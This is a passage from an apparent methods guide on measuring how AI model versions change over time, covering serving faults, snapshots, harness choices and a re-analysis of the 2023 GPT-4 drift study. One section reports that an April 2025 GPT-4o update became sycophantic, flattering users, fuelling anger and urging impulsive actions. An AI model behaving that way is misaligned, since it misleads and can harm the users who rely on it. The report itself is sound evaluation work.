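The remaining fault came from mismatched numerical precision. The model computed its probabilities in 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates Anthropic's code for Google's chips, converted some operations to 32 bits. Different parts of the calculation could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token was dropped from consideration. Anthropic had worked around one symptom in December 2024. On 26 August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable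 tokens. The same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect the degradation that users reported. McAllister attributes this partly to insensitive tests and partly to the fact that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations. The faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers.

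An examiner who ran a test in mid-August would have learned of the problem only weeks later. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, shows that the company opened the incident in early September, about a month after the first fault began, and added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September. The log dates the token fault from 26 August to 5 September, a day later at each end than McAllister's dates for Haiku 3.5, so it is prudent to treat scores from the day before or after any published window as doubtful. The repair may also have changed the service slightly. Anthropic switched to an exact method of choosing tokens and warned that users might notice small differences in which unlikely tokens the model could still choose.

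### GPT-4o in April 2025

In OpenAI's case the weights changed. The company began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see the behaviour was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. Within a week, "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different system prompt, and the old model again, with a mix of versions in use during each rollout.

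OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

The tests before launch covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. The small group of users who trialled the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive results. An outside examiner using a fixed test of mathematics or medicine would probably have found nothing unusual either.

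OpenAI didn't proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it conceded that its release notes hadn't included enough information about such changes. An examiner who tested ChatGPT that weekend might have had no way to know the model was new.

### Snapshots, aliases and web apps as test subjects

A pinned snapshot accessed through the API is the best version to test when comparing releases. Using one would have avoided the GPT-4o update and the Claude Code changes, but not the infrastructure faults. Anthropic says an infrastructure update is the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts behaving differently. API access also lets the examiner write the system prompt and set the effort. Keeping every layer fixed would require running downloaded weights on the examiner's own hardware, which is impossible for GPT and Claude models that the vendors serve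 only from their own or partners' systems.

Testing through an alias makes it less certain which weights were tested. In September 2025 Anthropic's *Models overview* said that aliases typically moved to a new snapshot within a week of its release, so a test through an alias in that week could have reached either version. Logging the model name that the service returns usually shows which one it was. Some aliases have no fixed snapshot that a tester could request instead. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* lists only one snapshot for the name chat-latest, which is chat-latest itself. On 24 June 2026, according to its changelog, OpenAI pointed this name at the newest version of Instant, the fast model in ChatGPT. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user had asked for a dated snapshot of GPT-5's fast chat model so that other researchers could reproduce published results. OpenAI shut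 down that model's alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, in July 2026.

The version is hardest to identify when testing the consumer web app, because the vendor controls every layer and can change any of them during a run. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's release notes are the nearest thing to a version history. The app is still the right thing to test when the question is what the public receives, and the large gap that Kirgis and colleagues found between GPT-4o on the website and through the API suggests that API results are a poor substitute. But a score from the app describes the app on a particular date more than it describes a version, so the examiner should label it by date.

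### Retirement, and testing versions side by side

Vendors eventually withdraw even pinned snapshots. OpenAI's *Deprecations* sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* sets a minimum of 60 days' notice for publicly released models.

| Snapshot | Notice given | Shutdown date |
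|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | 5 June 2026 | 5 August 2026 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |

After the shutdown, outsiders can re-mark the answers they have stored, but they can't ask the questions again, so they can't find out whether a low score came from an unlucky run or a bad prompt, or how the old version would have done on a new item. For example, Anthropic has retired from its own API all five models involved in the infrastructure faults of 2025, so an examiner who now suspects a score from that August can't rerun the test there. Of the four OpenAI models that the business benchmark compared, only GPT-5.4 will remain by mid-January 2027.

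An examiner can't plan a series around access to retired models, although some may remain available or return. Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement dates for Claude models and may serve one for longer than Anthropic does. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again at some point.

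When a new version comes out, the examiner can run the whole test on both it and its predecessor while the vendor still serves both. The two runs use the same harness over the same days, alternating between versions so that any fault in the service is likely to affect both. Suppose the old version scored 70% in March and the new one scores 75% in September, an apparent gain of 5 points. If the old version scores 73% when retested in September, the gain under equal conditions is 2 points. The other 3 come from chance or from something that changed after March in the vendor's service or the examiner's own software.

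It is better to run the test at launch than to wait for the retirement notice, because sixty days' notice leaves little time to arrange a run that needs human graders. The vendor's documentation also may not match the service. In August 2026 OpenAI listed two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, 26 March and 23 October, so the safest check is to send the model a request. OpenAI also changed its recommended replacement for GPT-5 from GPT-5.6 Sol in August to GPT-6.1 Sol by November, so the examiner should decide which version counts as the successor instead of relying on the vendor's table.

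Providers can remove API settings as well as models. Anthropic removed the temperature setting in the API version dated 21 October 2026, and requests that include it now return an error. Earlier API versions already rejected any non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models. An examiner who has been testing at a temperature of zero therefore can't do the same with the newer models, and needs to rerun the older models without the setting while they are still available.

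### The record each run should keep

For every run, the examiner should store the following with the answers:

- **The time of each request**, in UTC. A date alone may not show whether a run overlapped with a rollout, or with the worst hour of a fault.
- **The model name requested and the name returned**, for every answer.
- **The access route**: the vendor's API and its version, a reseller such as Bedrock, or the web app, with the subscription plan and any mode selected.
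- **Every setting**, including those left at their defaults, with the default in force that day. The details that Anthropic's Models API returns for each model, such as token limits and whether thinking can be turned off, are worth saving too.
- **The harness version, the tools and the full system prompt**, so far as the examiner can see them. Two runs in Claude Code a few days apart in April 2026 could have had different instructions.
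- **The state of the conversation**: new or resumed, and how long it had been idle. In a web app, the examiner should also note whether memory was on, since OpenAI found that stored memories made sycophancy worse in some cases.
- **Refusals and handovers**, item by item, with any message that another model was answering.
- **The raw output**, uncorrected. A stray Thai character in an English answer would have been useful evidence in August 2025.
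- **Copies of the vendor's release notes, status page and retirement dates** from the day of the run. OpenAI's API returns a shutdown date for some models. The examiner should check the status page again a month or two later, because vendors often report faults after the event.

The examiner should keep all of this in their own files, because a provider may close the service that stores it. OpenAI, for example, scheduled its Evals platform, where customers could build and run tests, to close on 30 November 2026, along with the service that stored their reusable prompts.

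## Keeping the test conditions comparable

A complete record shows whether two versions were tested under the same conditions, but the examiner still has to decide whether they should be. The examiner can give every version the same prompt, tools and limits, or give each version the setup that brings out its best performance. This choice can determine whether a new release seems to have improved a lot or hardly at all.

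### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small turn-based games for testing AI models. The model isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives results for one model in two harnesses. The standard harness gives every vendor's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter harness uses features that the vendor built for long tasks. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations by replacing the older parts with a summary.

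| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Gap in points | Cost, standard harness (thousands) | Cost, provider adapter (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $49.8 | $23.5 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38.2 | $21.3 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48.1 | $19.3 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $40.7 | $18.8 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37.3 | $18.1 |
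| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26.1 | $17.3 |

ARC Prize's summary compares the best score in each harness, 62.7% and 99.9%, but those two runs used different effort settings. At equal effort, the gap ranges from 35.9 points at max to 80.5 points at low. Picking the best of six runs also slightly favours lucky runs, and there is no obvious reason for high effort to beat max in the adapter.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November 2026. It scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% in the standard harness, according to Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. It gained 7.6 points over GPT-6 Astra in the standard harness but only 0.1 with the adapter, because the older version had almost no room left to improve there. The adapter added 29.7 points to GPT-6.2 Astra's score, about four times the gain from the version change in the standard harness. It added 47.7 points to the score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon,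 so an examiner can't convert scores from one harness to the other by adding a constant.

### What each policy measures

Testing under identical conditions shows the effect of changing only the model version. A company needs to know this if its software uses a prompt that nobody plans to rewrite. Identical conditions also suit comparisons between vendors, and they leave the examiner fewer choices that could favour one version.

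A best-setup test estimates capability. Vendors prefer it because their customers can use the features it relies on, and it suits buyers who will adapt their software to each release. It is also better for checking whether a model could do something dangerous, since a poor setup would make the model look safer than it is.

Identical conditions mislead when they suit one version better than another. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tries to explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had officially scored 7.8% and GPT-5.5 0.4%. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to summarise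 long conversations, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. When OpenAI turned both features on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

A harness that discards private reasoning can be fair to the first versions in a series, which did none, but penalise later versions that rely on it. In a dispute with OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in higher scores, ARC Prize said its official tests leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder, the two disagreed mainly about whether ARC Prize had used an older style of OpenAI interface that lacked some features.

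Testing each version in its best setup can mislead because the setup may contain part of the solution. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, in a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The "best" setup is also only the best one found so far. If an examiner spends a week tuning the harness for the new version but reuses last year's harness for the old one, part of the measured gain comes from the extra tuning. The old version needs the same amount of tuning with the same methods, which is possible only while the vendor still serves it. Tuning should use practice questions from outside the fixed test.

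### When to report both

The examiner can publish one score if the two policies give the same result, but should otherwise publish both, clearly labelled, as ARC Prize now does. Readers who will keep their old setup need a different number from those who will adopt the new one. The gap between the two scores also shows how much of a gain depends on the setup.

When each version has only one reported score, it is easy to compare scores obtained under different conditions. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights a score of 99.9%. Comparing that with GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% gives a gain of 92.1 points. The gain in the standard harness was 54.9 points, and the other 37.2 came from changing the harness and the effort level. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* still overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%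 on the public games in a harness with much the same features, so the harness alone can't account for most of Astra's score.

To separate the effect of a new version from the effect of a new setup, an examiner needs to test both the old and new versions in both the old and new setups, on the same questions. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the missing result is Sol's score with the adapter on the semi-private games, which the official scores come from. OpenAI's 38.3% can't replace it because that score comes from the public games, which are easier, at least for Sol. If four full runs cost too much, the examiner can run the second setup on a random sample of the questions.

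### One question at a time, or the whole test at once

The periodontology study *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* shows how much a less obvious setting can matter. The researchers gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 a 331-question exam in two ways. For the full test, they put every question into one prompt and the model answered them all in one reply. For the other, they sent the questions one at a time in a single conversation.

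| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Difference between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 82.78% (274 of 331) | 84.29% (279 of 331) | 1.51 points |
| Full test | 78.12% (257 of 329) | 80.85% (266 of 329) | 2.74 points |
| Difference between formats | 4.66 points | 3.44 points | |

Changing the test format shifted both models' scores by more than changing the model version did. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the study doesn't establish that format or version affects scores in general. But an examiner who gave GPT-4 the full test and GPT-5 single questions would have reported a gain of 6.2 points, and one who did the reverse would have reported a loss of 1.9.

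Many individual results changed between formats in ways these totals don't show. GPT-4 got 39 questions right only when they were asked one at a time and 23 right only in the full test. For GPT-5, the numbers were 38 and 27. About a fifth of each model's results therefore differed between formats, though some of that is probably ordinary variation, since the researchers ran each condition once. GPT-4's score on therapy questions rose from 42 of 77 in the full test to 65 when they were asked one at a time, while its score on oral pathology fell from 34 of 40 to 23. Because these changes are large and in opposite directions, it would be worth checking that each answer in the long reply was matched to the right question.

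Each full-test run lacked two responses, which the percentages exclude. If they count as wrong, GPT-4 drops to 77.64% and GPT-5 to 80.36%. Excluding two blanks makes little difference, but excluding 20 would raise a version's score a lot. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks missing outputs as incorrect, which is a sensible default as long as the examiner also reports how many there were. The periodontology figures have a bigger uncertainty. The study's results by subject add up to 259 correct answers for GPT-5's full test, but the text gives 266. With 259, GPT-5's lead over GPT-4 in that format shrinks from nine questions to two.

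The instructions also differed, because the researchers asked GPT-5, but not GPT-4, to state its confidence and cite sources. Any effect of that extra work is part of the measured difference between the versions. The researchers also asked each model the single questions in one conversation, so it could see its earlier questions and answers. A new conversation for each question would have prevented this.

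In the full test, GPT-5's odds of a correct answer fell by about 0.3% with each question. At that rate, a 90% chance on the first question drops to about 77% on the last. The researchers call this question fatigue. However, the examination groups its questions by topic, and the two hardest, diagnosis and therapy, appear to come in the second half. Shuffling the questions would show whether position or topic caused the decline.

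### Prompt wording and answer format

A prompt tuned on the old version tends to favour it. Versions can also respond differently to the same wording, as when GPT-4's response to step-by-step prompts changed in 2023. The examiner can make the results depend less on one phrasing by writing three or four wordings in advance, giving all of them to every version, and reporting the average and spread of the scores.

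An old answer format can penalise a newer version in two ways. An instruction to reply with a single letter has little effect on a model that answers at once, but it stops a model that would work through the problem in its reply from doing so. The program that extracts the answers may also misread a new style. If it takes the first capital letter that stands alone, it will read "A common mistake is to choose B, but the answer is C" as A. In Xu and Wu's results on IFBench, almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's decline came from formatting, which suggests how large such effects can be. The examiner should check a sample of the answers marked wrong for each new version, looking for correct ones in an unexpected form. If there are many, the examiner should re-mark every version with a more tolerant program.

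### Token limits

A token limit can distort scores more, because the model may reach it before answering. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With thinking mode on, the model repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens on 93% of the problems, and it scored 7.9%. With thinking off, the same weights scored 44% to 52% under the same limit. An examiner who tested the model only with thinking on and compared it with a predecessor that had no such mode could easily conclude that the newer model was much worse at mathematics.

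A higher limit might not have helped that model, since it was repeating itself. A more common problem is that the examiner chose the limit for models that answered immediately. If hidden reasoning counts towards a limit of 1,000 tokens, a newer version may use them all on reasoning and return nothing. A trial run with the newest version will show how many tokens it needs. The examiner can then rerun the older version at the higher limit and report how many answers from each version were cut off.

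### Attempts and temperature

If a model has a probability *p* of answering a question correctly, its chance of at least one correct answer in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 60%, three attempts give 93.6%. If the examiner instead requires all three answers to be correct, the chance is *p*^*k*, or 21.6%. Both rules are useful, but every version has to be scored under the same one.

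The number of attempts can also change which version looks better. Suppose the old version has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly, while the new one always gets the same 65% of questions right and always fails the rest. The new version leads by 65% to 60% on one attempt. If a question counts as correct when any of three attempts succeeds, the old version leads by 93.6% to 65%. An average over several attempts is the safest main score, because its expected value doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Averaging also reduces the effect of randomness, which matters because some newer models accept only the default temperature, so the examiner can't lower it to make answers more consistent.

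### Tools

Tools make it harder to attribute a result to the model. ARC Prize also tried GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run code. Astra wrote its own search algorithms, planners and game models, and for longer runs it produced small software libraries. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Running code also changes the comparison with the human baseline, because the people who set it had no code interpreter.

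Adding tools doesn't always help. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs, one of the winning teams in an ARC-AGI-3 competition, found that hand-crafted tools made results worse. An examiner who wants to measure each version's best performance therefore has to test it with and without the tools.

Vendors often update the model and its tools together. OpenAI released a faster Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra and reported that the two together completed tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol in the existing product. That comparison measures the speedup a customer would notice, but finding out how much of it came from the model would require running GPT-5.6 Sol in the new harness.

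### Reasoning effort and cost per question

Leaving effort at the default doesn't keep it constant, because vendors change their defaults, as Anthropic did for Claude Code in March 2026. Naming a level is better, though "high" in one version may not mean the same amount of work as "high" in the next. The level can affect both the size of the gain and which model leads. GPT-6 Astra improves on GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% in the standard harness by 54.9 points at max effort but only 9.7 at low. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, notes that Claude Fable 5.2 led an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis only at max effort and tied with its rivals one level lower.

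If the budget allows, the examiner should run each version at several spending levels and plot score against cost per question. ARC Prize does this on its leaderboard, where a line connects each model's results. Suppose a new version scores 80% at $2 a question and the old one scored 74% at $0.50. The new version's score is 6 points higher, but at four times the cost. If the old version scores 79% at $2 a question, the gain at equal cost is 1 point.

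Higher effort doesn't always cost more. GPT-6 Astra's max-effort runs were the cheapest in both harnesses, perhaps because a model that plans better needs fewer turns. A new version can also improve by doing the same work faster. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra at about 40 minutes per task and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol at about 75. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens. A series that records only scores would omit these savings. The examiner should log tokens and time as well as money, because a vendor can change its prices without changing the model.

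## A worked case: GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In July 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published a study that seemed to confirm many ChatGPT users' belief that GPT-4 had got worse since its release in March. The study's most quoted result came from testing GPT-4 on 500 numbers with one prompt. With other numbers or another prompt, the apparent decline shrinks, disappears or becomes a gain.

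*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API, at a temperature of 0.1 and with the default system prompt. The first version had four tasks: identifying primes, answering sensitive questions, writing code and solving visual puzzles. A revision raised the number to eight. Chen, Zaharia and Zou's workshop version, *Analyzing ChatGPT's Behavior Shifts Over Time*, kept only mathematics and code. According to Price (2024, *Journal Article*), the *Harvard Data Science Review* published the study in 2024.

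### Five hundred primes

The researchers asked each model whether a number, such as 17077, was prime, and told it to think step by step and then answer [Yes] or [No]. In the first version of the test, all 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4 labelled 97.6% of them correctly in March and 2.4% in June, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

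The numbers came from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether a model that starts with a wrong answer goes on to invent facts to support it. Using only primes suited that purpose, because a model that calls 9677 composite has to offer factors, and anyone can check that 13 × 745 is not 9677. But it also gave every question the same right answer, which made the set a poor measure of accuracy.

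Narayanan and Kapoor therefore tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's March snapshot almost always labeled them prime, and its June snapshot almost always labeled them composite. The pattern was reversed for GPT-3.5. They concluded that all four snapshots were equally bad at the task and that each mostly gave the same answer regardless of the number. On the original test, that answer was correct for March GPT-4 and June GPT-3.5.

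### Two kinds of composite number

In their revision, Chen, Zaharia and Zou kept the 500 primes and added 500 composites of their own. On this balanced test, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 still declined, by about a third as much as in the original test, although Narayanan and Kapoor's results on composites had suggested no decline at all.

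Both teams took their composites from the range 1,000 to 20,000. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied pairs of primes and threw out any product with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't get the answer from the last digit. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew uniformly from all the composites in the range, most of which are easy to recognize as composite. Neither paper gives the proportions, but a direct count shows that the range contains 16,907 composites, of which 67% are even or end in 5, and 82% are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Only 906, or 5.4%, have no factor below 30. A uniform draw of 500 would include about 27 of these harder numbers, the only kind Narayanan and Kapoor used.

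| Numbers tested | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| 500 primes and 500 uniformly drawn composites | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| The uniformly drawn composites alone | about 70% | 99.8% | about +29 points |
| 500 composites with no factor below 30 | nearly all wrong | nearly all right | large gain |

The third row is a reconstruction. The revised paper's breakdown of answers implies that June GPT-4 got 499 of the 500 composites right and 12 of the 500 primes, the same 2.4% as in the first version. If the March result on the primes also carried over, March GPT-4 got 488 primes and 352 composites right. A test using only composites would then have shown a large improvement from March to June.

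The count also suggests that the March score may have required little more than checking the last digit. A model that calls a number composite if it is even or ends in 5, and prime otherwise, would get every prime right and about 67% of uniformly drawn composites, for a total of 83.7%. March GPT-4 scored 84.0%. Neither team drew this inference, and the match doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit, but the sample answers in the paper are consistent with it. March GPT-4 correctly rejected 16450 and 9175, and it accepted 4323 after wrongly stating that dividing it by 3 leaves a remainder.

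### Did GPT-4 do the working?

Narayanan and Kapoor said that the models appeared to check for factors but mostly did not. They quoted March GPT-4's answer on 19997, which lists the primes up to 139 and then states, without any division, that none of them divides the number. They would have accepted a remainder for each prime as clear evidence of reasoning, and they acknowledged that answers between these two cases were harder to classify.

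Some of the transcripts in the paper's appendix come close to that standard. For 9241, March GPT-4 wrote out quotients for 21 primes, and 15 of them are correct to four decimal places. The other six are slightly wrong, as one would expect from an unreliable calculation but hardly from a pretended one. When the researchers asked about 19997 again, GPT-4 gave a quotient for each prime this time. The researchers selected these few examples, so they show that the March snapshot sometimes did the divisions, but not how often. Its failure on Narayanan and Kapoor's composites suggests that it seldom checked well enough to find a factor of 31 or more.

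The revision added a task that is harder to pass by guessing. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 is happy because 1² + 3² = 10 and 1² + 0² = 1. The task had 500 questions, each requiring a count of the happy numbers in a short interval, and the right answer was never more than 4. March GPT-4 got 83.6% right, while June GPT-4, which answered 1 most of the time, got 35.2%. Since a nearly constant answer is right only about a third of the time, the March snapshot must have been calculating in most cases. Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the first version of the study, which didn't include this task.

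### The step-by-step instruction

The June snapshot did not follow the instruction to think step by step. Its answers to the prime questions averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]", compared with 638.3 in March. On happy numbers, the average fell from 2,163.5 characters to 10.0. Chen, Zaharia and Zou checked how much this mattered by asking the same questions without the instruction.

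| Task and prompt | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite, step by step | 84.0% | 51.1% | −32.9 points |
| Prime or composite, answer only | 59.6% | 51.0% | −8.6 points |
| Happy numbers, step by step | 83.6% | 35.2% | −48.4 points |
| Happy numbers, answer only | 27.0% | 32.0% | +5.0 points |

Without the instruction, about three-quarters of the decline on primes disappears, and the June snapshot does slightly better on happy numbers. The two snapshots differed much less in how well they could answer immediately than in whether this phrase got them to write out their working.

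Zhang and colleagues had already produced a similar swing in accuracy without a change of version. They tested GPT-4 in May 2023, before OpenAI's first update to it, so they must have used the March model. When they asked it directly about the same set of primes, it was right less than half the time. When they added "Let's think step by step", it was right at least 90% of the time. Anyone who compared the two results without noticing the change of prompt would have wrongly concluded that the model had undergone a large improvement.

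The position of the answer also affected the score. March GPT-3.5 tended to write "[No]" first, then work through the steps and conclude that the number was prime, but the scoring counted the "[No]". Part of GPT-3.5's improvement by June came from putting the answer after the reasoning.

### Code that failed because of its wrapping

The coding task used the 50 newest problems in the "easy" category of LeetCode, a site for programming practice. The prompt asked for code only, and the researchers sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. GPT-4 passed 52% of the problems in March and 10% in June.

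Most of the June replies failed because the snapshot had begun to put Markdown code markers (three backticks, with the word "python") around its programs. A chat window uses these markers to display code neatly, but the judge tried to run them as part of the program. SiliconANGLE's *Research paper suggests OpenAI’s GPT-4 may have become less accurate* (2023) reported Narayanan's objection that code with added text around it isn't necessarily less correct. The software engineer Simon Willison made much the same point.

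In the revised paper, the researchers accepted the objection and rescored the replies with the non-code text removed. The March version of GPT-4 stayed at 52%, while the June version rose from 10% to 70%. The same stored answers show a fall of 42 points or a gain of 18, depending on the scoring rule. The test had only 50 problems, so the gain amounts to nine more passes. By then, Gizmodo had reported that GPT-4's coding ability had deteriorated.

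Formatting also affected some of the other results:

- In a test of following instructions, the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets. GPT-4's compliance fell from 99.5% to 0.5%, because the June snapshot capitalised the first letter.
- In a question-answering task that used LangChain, a software framework for building AI applications, GPT-4 rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. In the paper's example, March GPT-4 had found the right answer, but LangChain couldn't parse the reply.

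The LangChain result shows that formatting can exaggerate gains as well as losses. Critics focused on the declines, but their objection also applies to GPT-4's largest improvement in the study.

### Capability or behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that everything in the paper was consistent with a change in behaviour and that none of it showed a loss of capability. Kapoor later suggested to Scientific American that if OpenAI's fine-tuning after March happened to include fewer primes and more composites, GPT-4's default answer could have moved from yes to no without changing its ability to recognise primes. This is speculation, since nobody outside OpenAI has seen the data, and it doesn't explain why the June snapshot also stopped showing its working on a different task.

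Zou answered that the study had a different purpose. He told Confino (2023), in *Over just a few months, ChatGPT went from correctly answering a simple math problem …*, that its main message was that such drifts happen and that people need to monitor them. He told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse. Changes in behaviour can still affect users. A program that feeds GPT-4's output straight into an interpreter breaks if the output includes markers around the code, even when the code itself is correct. Kathy McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that people learn how to prompt a model and then have to start again when it changes.

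Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, writing that a frustrated user takes little comfort from hearing that a capability still exists but needs a new prompt. The two sides were therefore closer than the headlines suggested. But the paper's wording is less careful than Zou's was in interviews. Its abstract describes June GPT-4 as "poor" at telling primes from composites, and it treats the capital letter in "[Yes]" as evidence of a reduced ability to follow instructions.

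The critics' case was also incomplete, because they showed only that the evidence for a loss of capability was weak, not that there was no loss. To settle the question, someone would have had to find a prompt that got the June snapshot to write out a remainder for every possible factor, then test both snapshots with it on hard composites as well as primes. Neither team reported such a test, and OpenAI has since shut down the June snapshot.

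### Two announced versions

The researchers compared two GPT-4 snapshots with different names, but news reports often described the study as if one model had changed. SiliconANGLE, for example, wrote that the researchers had tested GPT-4 in March and again three months later. Confino also misreported the 97.6% figure, which covers 500 numbers, as the share of times GPT-4 recognised 17077 as prime when asked.

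OpenAI introduced the new snapshot, gpt-4-0613, on 13 June in *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) and said that the alias gpt-4 would move to it on 27 June. Developers could keep using the March snapshot by requesting gpt-4-0314. The study therefore didn't detect a silent update. Because it used the API, it also didn't establish what ChatGPT's users had been getting when they complained.

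OpenAI's announcement called the new version improved and "more steerable" but didn't warn that it might skip its working or wrap its code. Willison (2023), who doubted that GPT-4 had declined, thought the lack of release notes might be the biggest story. On 20 July, two days after the study appeared, OpenAI added a note to the announcement saying that most metrics had improved but performance on some tasks might have got worse. OpenAI gave this as its reason for letting developers pin a version.

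### Which claims survive

GPT-4's behaviour under these fixed prompts changed between the snapshots, and a swing of 95 points is far too large to be chance. The researchers measured chance variation for only one model and one task, GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. When they ran the same snapshot twice, 2.8% of its answers changed for March and 7.0% for June, compared with 27% between March and June. Kaplan calls this the closest published counterpart to the repeat test in his own work on drift. Zou's advice to keep monitoring the models is also still sound.

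The March snapshot failed on composites without small factors, so the claim that GPT-4 had been good at recognising primes and lost the ability is wrong. The rescored results also contradict the claim that it had become worse at writing code. The study does not support the rumour that OpenAI had deliberately weakened GPT-4 to save money, and Zaharia confirmed that the researchers weren't suggesting it.

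The discredited reading still circulates. In *Temporal Stability and Few-Shot Prompting in Math Task Assessment*, Fox, Robles and colleagues (2026) cite the fall from 84% to 51% as an example of performance declining within a model, and describe such drift as a change in underlying capabilities. Their own experiment suggests otherwise. Coteach, an AI tool for mathematics teachers, classified nine of 12 school tasks correctly in October 2025 and six of 12 seven weeks later, which they call a substantial loss of capability. Immediately after the second test, they gave Coteach the same tasks with eight worked examples in the prompt, and it got nine right again. Twelve tasks are too few to settle much, and the examples supplied information that the original prompt lacked. But if a new prompt can restore the old score in the same session, a change in behaviour is the first explanation to consider.

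## Deciding whether a difference between versions is real

Most new releases change the score on a fixed test by only a few points, compared with GPT-4's 95-point swing on prime numbers. A change that small can come from luck in which questions the test contains or in how the model happened to answer them. The standard error estimates how far luck typically pushes a measured difference from its true value. By convention, a difference of about two standard errors or more counts as statistically significant.

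### A Brazilian examination, taken by two versions

*A multi-model longitudinal assessment of ChatGPT performance on medical residency examinations* (Souto, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) compares GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 1,041 multiple-choice questions from the 2022 and 2023 examinations that select Brazilian doctors for specialist training. The researchers typed each question into the ChatGPT website, using GPT-4 in September 2023 and GPT-4o between July and September 2024. GPT-4 got 846 right (81.3%) and GPT-4o got 894 (85.9%), a gain of 4.6 percentage points. There were 92 questions that both versions missed.

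These counts are enough to reconstruct how the two sets of results overlap. GPT-4 missed 195 questions. GPT-4o missed 92 of those and answered the other 103 correctly. GPT-4o missed 147 questions in total, so the other 55 were questions GPT-4 got right.

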